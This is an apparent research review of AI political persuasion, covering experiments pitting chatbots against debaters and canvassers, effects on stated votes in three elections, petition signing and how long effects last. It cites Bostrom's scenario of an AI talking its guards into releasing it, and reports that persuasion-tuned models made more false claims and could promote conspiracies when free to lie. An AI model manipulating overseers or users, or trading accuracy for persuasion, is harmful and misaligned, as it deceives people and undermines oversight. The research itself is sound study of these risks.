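Another argument is that great intelligence cannot always make up for having too few moves. A chess program that started with only half its pieces could lose to a mediocre player, however well it calculated. An AI system limited to text may be in a similar position, because people often influence each other by offering money, status or company, as well as by what they say. The system also has to work out what a person believes from the little they type.

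Persuasion may also leave less room for skill than chess does. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligent opponent can do no better than draw. Persuasion is much more complicated, but its results depend heavily on chance and circumstances. Politicians famous for their charisma usually rose to power only once, in one country and at a favourable moment. If their success depended mostly on timing, a machine that copied their skill would gain less than their careers suggest.

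These arguments are stronger against sudden control through tricks than against ordinary persuasion. In Mercier's account, people change their minds when they hear good reasons or trust the speaker, which leaves room for an AI system with better arguments or a long record of useful answers to persuade them. The same mechanisms that protect people from an unknown propagandist might lead them to trust such a system on politics.

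The argument about narrow channels is convincing for a single message of a few hundred words, but less so for an AI system that someone consults every day for years. The argument from history is weaker still. Politicians get very few chances to repeat their success in a new setting, so their failure to repeat it is weak evidence about skill.

### The case for superhuman persuasion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation among the abilities that could give an advanced AI system power over people. A system that understood human psychology well enough might recruit supporters, influence governments, or talk the people guarding it into letting it out. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in October 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence.

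Bostrom describes what such an ability would make possible, and Altman gives a forecast without a detailed argument. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, give more specific reasons why AI might persuade better than people. A system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best. It does not get tired or lose patience, and it can return to a subject as often as needed. It can learn from far more conversations than any person could have in a lifetime. It can also take on a role, such as counsellor, and people may then trust it as they would someone qualified for that role.

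Burtell and Woodside also describe disadvantages. An AI system has no body language and cannot speak from first-hand experience, and people may distrust it because it is new or because they dislike the company that owns it. People often adopt the views of those around them, but when Burtell and Woodside wrote, it was unclear whether people would do the same in private conversations with a machine.

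Participants in online debates about AI risk have offered three further arguments. One is that some people are far more charismatic than others, and general intelligence helps in almost every occupation, so there is no obvious reason for the limit of persuasion to lie exactly at the level of the best human. This is plausible for conversation, but there is little evidence of human skill at choosing campaign messages, since experienced professionals predict no better than the public which ones will work. Their failure might mean that there is little skill to have, or that nobody has acquired it yet.

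Another argument against a ceiling is that people's preferences conflict. A voter may want lower taxes, better hospitals and a smaller deficit, but no candidate can deliver all three. A persuader who knew this could move the voter towards Ortiz by talking about hospitals, or towards her opponent by talking about taxes. Zaller argues that people answer survey questions according to the considerations that come to mind, which makes this plausible. But the other side can use the same conflict to move the voter back, and the effect may fade once the voter thinks about something else.

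The third argument is that AI could have larger effects than human campaigns by giving people more attention, even without superhuman skill. Human campaigns cannot spend hours with each voter, so field experiments mostly measure the effects of a few minutes of contact. Friends and spouses may influence people much more, partly because they talk with them for years. An AI system with ordinary social skills could give that kind of attention to millions of people at once, if they chose to spend the time with it.

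This seems the most convincing of the three arguments, because campaign experiments have hardly tested it. The closest evidence is the experiment in which researchers paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, which changed some beliefs but had no detectable effect on votes. But a television programme cannot answer a viewer's objections, and the experiment lasted only a month, which is short compared with a friendship.

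### What each view predicts

The two sides expect different results from experiments on AI persuasion.

| Test | If the audience sets the limit | If the quality of the message sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI and skilled people get the same time, topic and audience | AI does about as well as the best people | AI does clearly better |
| Developers build more capable models or train them to persuade | Effects soon stop growing | Effects keep growing |
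| AI argues for a well-known candidate in a general election | Votes barely move, even if the same system changes opinions on issues | Votes move more as the system improves |
| AI learns each person's reasons and answers them | Little gain over one good general message | A clear gain over one good general message |

Some results would fit both views. If effects stopped growing as models improved, the audience might have reached its limit, or developers might have run out of ways to make the models more persuasive. A large effect on an obscure issue would be weak evidence about presidential elections, since both sides accept that people are easier to persuade when they know less.

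As a rough benchmark, the best of 1,000 familiar advertisements should move a presidential vote by about 2 points in a survey taken immediately afterward. If a conversation with AI moved it by 5 points on the same measure, the effect would be about 12 standard deviations above that of the average advertisement. Researchers could not realistically find an ordinary advertisement that strong by testing more of them, so the limit on persuasion would have to be higher than the advertising experiments suggest. To attribute the larger effect to the AI system's skill, though, researchers would also need to show that a person given the same amount of time with similar voters persuaded fewer of them.

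## Is AI a better persuader than people?

In typed conversations about policy, the best AI systems now change people's opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. The AI's lead is about four to six points on a 0 to 100 scale, and it disappears when the AI has to write as briefly and slowly as a person. For single written messages, the largest test found no AI model clearly better than human writers, although the newest models it included date from 2024.

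Most of these experiments measure agreement with a policy in scale points, which the researchers often call "percentage points".

### Single messages

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a meta-analysis of seven early studies, from 2023 to 2025, in which AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. Results varied widely with the model, topic and format.

Larger language models do better at many tasks, so *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also write more persuasive messages. The researchers had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the largest probably had at least 300 billion. They randomly assigned 25,982 American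 adults to read one of these messages, a message written by a human researcher, or nothing, and then asked how much they agreed with the policy.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 scale points (interval 4.1 to 7.5). Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly, and a model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the best commercial models of the time. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. The best-fitting curve implies that a model a hundred times larger than the largest would move opinion only about 1.25 points more.

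Many of the smallest models wrote incoherent messages or strayed off topic. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for this, model size no longer had a significant effect. The leading models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance.

The effects of individual messages varied, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points even after allowing for the issue and the model. Some of that spread may come from garbled messages, but choosing the right message could still increase persuasion more than using a larger model.

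### What conversation adds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported three much larger experiments. In these, 76,977 British adults talked by text with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions, and rated their agreement with it before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay.

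A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinion 6.9 scale points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, conversation added 2.9 points. The smaller experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear gain from interaction. The *Science* result is more precise, but it doesn't show that the exchange itself persuades people, because a conversation also gives them more to read.

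The researchers then measured what makes a model more persuasive in conversation.

| Change | Gain (scale points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
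| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in their post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers can therefore make a model more persuasive without making it larger, and perhaps without intending to.

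The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At every turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made a model with only 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

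The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on deep canvassing, the method of exchanging personal stories that worked in Broockman and Kalla's field experiments, did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. AI has no experiences to share, so this is poor evidence about how well stories work when people tell them.

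Personalisation added little, which fits the weak results for microtargeting. The researchers gave models each participant's reasons for their view and, in some versions, their age, party and other characteristics. No method added more than one point. But any model in a conversation can respond to what the person types, so the experiment measures only the value of knowing more in advance.

A system that combined the best model, instructions and training would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average system in the experiments. Among people who disagreed at the start, it would move opinion by 26.1 points.

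### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 percent of claims failed fact-checking, compared with 16 percent on average. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent.

Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness did not rise. It is more likely that models made false claims because they ran out of true ones when producing many supporting facts.

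*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models argued with 3,996 Americans for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When the models were free to lie, they could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that persuasion depends partly on how much usable material a position has, and a false position has less when the persuader can't lie.

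### AI against expert persuaders

The *Science* experiments did not include human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies with a partner, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

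The human persuaders came from four groups:

- 132 ordinary people from an online panel
- 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers

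The experts had strong financial incentives to be persuasive. The best in each expert group won up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with AI's. The debaters chose the ten policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion (scale points) | AI's lead (scale points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
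|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The first four leads come from three pooled experiments, in which AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points. The last comes from comparing the coached debaters with AI in the second experiment alone.

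Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, read its instructions, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). They trailed AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it.

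AI's average effect was 13.9 points, while the highest estimated effect among the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9, so a few weak human persuaders do not explain AI's lead. People within each group differed little in persuasiveness, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Among participants who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

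The second experiment also tested a version of AI that wrote shorter, slower replies. Normally, AI replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restricted version averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The slowed AI may have been slightly less persuasive per word than the debaters, since it wrote roughly 350 words to their 280 and only tied. It wrote more because its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges and theirs averaged 4.7. When AI did win, it therefore seems to have done so by writing more rather than by choosing better words.

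The debaters had to type their replies. They could not paste prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their partner, and they typed about 34 words a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, and AI could not talk much faster in a spoken conversation, so people might close much of the gap there. None of the four experiments tested this.

### Do more claims explain AI's lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI was more persuasive than people because it supplied more information. AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, people trailed AI by only 0.9 points, and the interval included zero.

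Participants' ratings are consistent with this. Slowing AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven points.

This is good evidence that the amount of text matters, but weaker evidence that the claims in it do. The researchers randomly varied the speed and length of replies, and the number of claims changed with them. Long, instant replies might also persuade people by leaving them less time to think of objections. The 89 percent figure describes group averages, so it can't show how much claims matter to any one person.

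Even if claims do matter, it is unclear why. Each one might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, so the claims did not have to be true to persuade. Participants were also barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

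Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how well seven models persuaded 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on lower college fees for unauthorised immigrants. They reused the instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study. These instructions raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points, measured as the change in the share of people taking the AI's side, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11.

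Chen and colleagues also rated the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved, while suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest relation. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so a model may have suggested a petition because the person already seemed convinced. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that more evidence is always more persuasive.

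The comparison with a video of a human advocate is less informative than the contest with debaters. On immigration, conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted no more than a minute, while a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the AI. The experiment shows that talking with AI can persuade more people than a short advertisement, but it doesn't show that AI is more persuasive in the same amount of time.

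Another proposed explanation is that AI sounds more certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9 percent of the time when the partner was human. The gap was larger when the partner argued for a wrong answer (46 percent against 35) than for a right one (89 against 85).

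Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it expressed more conviction. In the contest with debaters, however, AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead. Claude's influence also declined over successive quiz questions, while human partners' influence did not. People who receive bad advice from a fluent partner may learn to discount what that partner says.

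### Is there a limit to information?

If claims drive persuasion, each additional claim seems to persuade less than the one before. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and moved opinion by nearly 10 points, or about 0.8 points per claim. Another 25 claims added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 each.

If every tripling of the number of claims adds another 4.2 points, the next gain of that size would require about 114 claims per conversation. At the same number of words per claim, the AI would have to write about 5,900 words instead of 1,900. At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, that would take 25 minutes to read instead of eight. An AI can write that much in seconds, but few people would want to read it.

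Newer models may fit more claims into each message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a recent chatbot given the same persuasion instructions as in the *Science* experiments made 2.0 claims per message, almost three times the average in those experiments. A model could also choose better claims, which would make it more persuasive without requiring more effort from the reader. The contest with debaters shows little sign of this so far, since AI did no better than they did at the same length and speed.

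### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus, had them talk with an AI, a professional canvasser or a non-political chatbot, and then let them give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

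Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). AI persuaded more people to give, but it had a larger effect on how much donors gave. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the money was real, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than making a monthly donation. The canvassers also had to work by text, whereas street fundraisers normally work in person.

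In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from all four experiments. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Effect immediately after the conversation (scale points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (scale points) | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
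| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI's effect had fallen to about 14 percent of its original size, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations from a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

The remaining 1.9 points suggest that at least part of the original change was genuine, because people are unlikely to keep up an answer for months just to please a researcher. Decay also seems to slow over time, as it does for advertising. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different models and participants.

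### How far was the message the limit?

The contest with debaters comes closest so far to testing directly whether better messages can overcome the limits of human persuasion. AI and skilled people had the same topics, the same kind of audience and similar amounts of time, and AI was clearly more persuasive. Opinions about policy can therefore be moved further than the best human efforts had moved them, at least in typed conversation.

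Even a capable AI model changes opinion little with a few sentences in passing, and has more effect in a full conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that slipped arguments about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, into people's everyday chats. Among those who received at least one such argument, opinion moved by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one conversation devoted to the subject.

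The human persuaders were strong, but not the strongest imaginable. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) distinguishes typical professionals from people at the peak of human ability, such as Bill Clinton in in-person political conversations. Linch also counts building relationships and capturing attention as part of persuasion, which a 14-minute chat between strangers barely tests. A trusted friend might still be more persuasive than AI.

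The audience was also unusually easy to reach, because participants were paid volunteers who read what their partner wrote. They were giving opinions on policies rather than choosing between parties. AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

The results for ordinary people show how much these conditions matter. With no training or preparation, they moved opinion by 4.7 scale points, while experienced canvassers in the field experiments had almost no effect on votes near a general election. The units differ, but skill can't explain the contrast, because the untrained people had the larger effect. Most of the difference between the canvassers' near-zero effect and a 13-point change in opinion therefore seems to come from the setting and the question, and a smaller part from AI.

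AI's effect in the contest was about 1.9 times that of professional canvassers. If the same multiple applied near a general election, Kalla and Broockman's estimate for personal contact would rise from 0.58 percentage points of vote share to 1.1. Without the North Carolina flyers, it would rise from about 0.1 to 0.2. If the true effect of a canvasser is zero, a persuader 1.9 times as effective would also have no effect.

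## Does AI move votes as well as opinions?

Conversations with AI can change how people say they will vote. In experiments during three national elections, one chat raised a candidate's share of stated votes by a little over one percentage point in the American presidential race and by about four or five in Canada and Poland. The experiments measured what people said minutes after the chat, not how they later voted.

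### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The US experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024 with 2,306 people from online survey panels. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), estimated their chance of voting and named the candidate they would choose. They also picked the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why.

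A computer then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. The AI received the person's earlier answers and could search the internet. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the main questions again. The Canadian and Polish experiments used nearly the same design, but everyone discussed a policy.

The table compares people who talked to opposing chatbots and gives 95% confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI.

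| Election | People compared | Gap in preference (scale points) | Gap in stated votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4); Trump 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Carney 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8); Poilievre 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025, first round | 523 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Trzaskowski 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4); Nawrocki 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

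Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions. If both were equally persuasive, one chat shifted stated votes by half of each gap, or 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points in the United States, 4.2 to 4.9 in Canada and 3.1 to 4.7 in Poland. On the preference scale, one chat shifted people by about 1.4 points in the United States and five in Canada and Poland.

In the peer review file for the same paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers report a larger shift in stated votes, about ten percentage points, among Canadians and Poles who had not originally supported the AI's candidate. This figure is less reliable because it comes from comparing people's answers before and after the chat. Nobody in this group supported the candidate at the start, so anyone who wavered or misclicked could only add to the candidate's total. Comparing randomly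 assigned groups avoids this problem.

One reviewer also pointed out that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale has conceded very little. This objection does not apply to the separate question about vote choice, where stated votes did change.

Just before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Question 4, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without strong views, those who talked to an AI arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 scale points (17.0 to 28.5) more favourable than those who talked to one arguing against it. The average effect of one chat was half that gap, or about 11 points. Compared with control groups, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards the measure and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. These figures measure support rather than votes, but they are several times larger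 than the shift in the presidential race.

### Why the American presidential race moved least

Campaign experiments found the same contrast between ballot measures and presidential elections, and party labels are one likely reason. But labels can't explain why Canadians and Poles shifted more than three times as much as Americans, since well-known parties backed the candidates in those countries too.

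Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, so the AI had less to tell them. Several results fit this explanation. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested an AI told not to use facts or evidence. The gap in preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 scale points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. If much of the AI's effect came from facts, the effect should be smallest where voters already know the most. In exploratory analyses, people who were more involved in politics also moved less.

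The experiment with the restricted AI shows that an AI persuades less when it can't reason with people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because the AI's instructions also ruled out rational argument, counterevidence and critical thinking. One reviewer called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing". The AI told stories and used metaphors instead, such as comparing Mark Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters. Claims also don't seem to have needed to be true to persuade people. The AI made more inaccurate claims for Trump than for Harris, and the researchers found no association between accuracy and persuasiveness.

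Differences between the experiments might also explain part of the variation between countries. About half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, which worked less well than discussing policy. The published estimates imply an American gap of about 3.8 scale points for policy and 2.0 for personal qualities. The policy gap is the fairer comparison with Canada and Poland, but it is still less than half the size of theirs.

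The Polish results count against another possible explanation, that voters switch more easily when they have several parties to choose from. When Lin and colleagues asked how people would vote in a runoff between the two leading candidates, the gaps were 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki, larger than in the first round. A two-way choice therefore doesn't prevent persuasion, although decades of two-party politics might still make Americans harder to persuade.

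The researchers also told the American AI to win opponents over and, at the same time, to make them less likely to vote. They acknowledge that this may have sent mixed messages.

Prior knowledge seems the best-supported explanation, but the three countries differ in too many ways to be sure. A better test would have the same AI argue for a famous candidate and an obscure one, both with party labels, to the same group of voters.

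The AI's skill is also hard to judge from these results, because no human persuaders took part. Canadians talked to one of three AI models and Poles to one of two. No model was clearly more persuasive than the others, but the comparisons were too imprecise to detect differences of a few points.

### Comparing a chat with an advertisement

In an earlier draft, the researchers called the chats "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". A reviewer asked them to soften the claim, and in the revision they conceded that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of ads, particularly in the American race.

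The survey experiments on campaign videos support the more cautious wording. One chat about Harris and Trump had an effect of about 1.4 scale points, as much as an advertisement at the 95th percentile in the 2020 presidential race and more than the average of 0.85. The comparison is rough because participants in the video experiments answered questions about one candidate at a time, and the experiments tested only Democratic and left-leaning campaigns. The chat shifted stated votes by less than the two points expected from the best of 1,000 such advertisements.

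The chat also took about 16 times as long as a 30-second advertisement. Per minute of the voter's attention, the average advertisement moved support by 1.7 points and the chat by less than 0.2. This comparison favors the advertisement, because a second advertisement usually adds less than the first, and nobody knows how much eight minutes of advertisements would move support. An experiment could measure this by showing a third group campaign videos for as long as the other groups talk to the AI.

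In Canada and Poland, a chat with an AI shifted opinions by about five scale points, more than twice the average for advertisements in the 2018 American races. But Lin and colleagues did not show advertisements to Canadian or Polish voters. If those voters were easier to persuade in general, advertisements might also have worked better on them.

### What remained a month later

Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,936 of the Americans again, an average of 41 days after the chat. In their main analysis, they tested whether people whose answers changed more during the chat were still further from their starting point at the follow-up. By this measure, about 34 percent of the change in preference remained.

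This method can indicate lasting persuasion when there was none. Suppose someone carelessly marks 60 in the first survey, then gives their true view, 70, in the next two. The chat appears to have caused a lasting ten-point shift, although it had no effect. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because both later answers still reflect the same true view.

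Comparing the two randomly assigned groups at the follow-up is safer. The gap in preference was then about a quarter of its original size, or less than one scale point, and could have been due to chance. In stated votes, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to choose Harris (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the two groups were equally likely to choose Trump (a gap of 0.0, interval −2.6 to 2.6). Some of the effect may have lasted, but the experiment was too small to measure how much.

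The chats took place at least two months before the election. That far ahead, the more successful canvasses and phone campaigns have gained more votes per contact than one AI chat did. The American result therefore doesn't show that AI can change votes for president in the last weeks before an election, which canvassers could not do.

The Canadian and Polish results are more relevant to late persuasion, because those chats apparently took place in the last few weeks of the campaigns. They suggest that even then, voters can change their stated choice between party candidates. Since participants answered immediately after the chat, it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted until election day.

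### Changing minds and getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured what people did after talking to an AI. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the voting system. A control group discussed a neutral topic. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

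| Outcome | Effect of talking with AI |
|---|---|
| Signed the petition, first experiment | 12.8 percentage points |
| Signed the petition, second experiment | 19.7 percentage points |
| Donation from a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | £0.08 |
| Gave charity money to the organisation instead of an alternative, second experiment | 6.1 percentage points |
| Support for the petition, second experiment | 0.15 standard deviations |

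The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second. With so few versions, these correlations are very imprecise. The intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

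A comparison of persuasion strategies gives better evidence. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

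The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this resembles the difference between persuasion and mobilisation in election campaigns. An AI's ability to win arguments may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can get supporters to vote.

In the election experiments, the AI mobilised voters somewhat, but this effect was much smaller than its effect on signatures. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI rated their chance of voting 2.2 scale points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris AI. The corresponding gap for Harris supporters was 2.1 points. Most participants had already put their chance of voting at 100 percent. Among the rest, the gaps were 4.0 and 5.2 points. The AI did not noticeably discourage the opposing candidate's supporters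 from voting, although the researchers had told it to try. Results in Canada and Poland were inconsistent.

Participants could also say they would not vote, so some of the gains in stated votes may have come from people deciding to vote rather than changing sides.

Signing a petition is easier than voting. Participants could sign straight after the chat without leaving home, and nobody was arguing for the other side. A voter may have to remember the argument for weeks, hear opposing arguments and then go to a polling station. The effect on signatures shows that AI can get people to do more than change a survey answer, but it can't be used to estimate how many votes AI would change.

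### Stated votes and real ones

None of these experiments measured actual votes. Lin and colleagues did not want to influence the elections, so they told participants beforehand that the AI had been instructed to persuade them. This precaution was reasonable, but it meant they could only study how people said they would vote.

Velez and colleagues compared one openly persuasive AI conversation with eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and estimated how each would change a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. They counted support for the policy as a vote in favour and every other answer as a vote against. The open conversation moved the result by 21 percentage points (interval 16.9 to 24.9), and hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point (interval −1.6 to 3.7). The first result is further evidence that AI can have large effects on issues without party labels. But the researchers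 chose this analysis after the experiment, and people may be more cautious in a real vote that could bring the policy into force.

Real voters may also be more suspicious than the participants were. Nature Asia (2025) warns that the results of the election experiments might not carry over to real politics because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the American experiment, though, the researchers had told participants that the AI was neutral and that the study was about how people and AI interact. A voter who knows that Ortiz's campaign runs the chatbot has more reason to distrust it. Reviewers also worried that people who join survey panels and agree to talk to an AI may be unusually open to its arguments.

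A campaign could test whether its chatbot changes votes by offering it in randomly chosen precincts and comparing their official counts with those in other precincts, as Pons did with canvassing in France. It could also survey individual voters after the election.

Either kind of trial would need to be large. Lin and colleagues could detect small effects with 2,306 people because they asked the same questions twice, minutes apart, and the first answers predicted the second very well. Without such earlier answers, a trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of 1.3 percentage points, even if everyone in the treatment group talked to the chatbot.

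## Could persuasive AI reach enough voters?

A chatbot run by a campaign would probably change very few votes, however persuasive it was, because few people agree to talk to one. About half of American adults already use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, although only 8 percent say they use them for information about the 2026 elections. A general assistant that favoured one side could reach many more voters than a campaign's chatbot, but its effect on each might be very small.

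### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that researchers pay too little attention to how many people see a message. The most widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

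Suppose a typical post for Ortiz reaches 10,000 people and persuades 0.5 percent of them, or 50 voters. The best of 1,000 presidential advertisements is roughly 2.3 times as persuasive as the average one, and a post with that advantage would win 115 voters from the same audience. A typical post that reached a million people would win 5,000.

Research on Facebook posts about Covid vaccines found a similar pattern. According to *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report on work by Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than other vaccine-sceptical posts. But many more people saw the unflagged posts, such as a story about a young, healthy person who died after being vaccinated. The unflagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user,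 and the flagged posts by 0.05. These estimates multiply each post's estimated effect by its views, so they are less certain than a measured fall in vaccinations would be.

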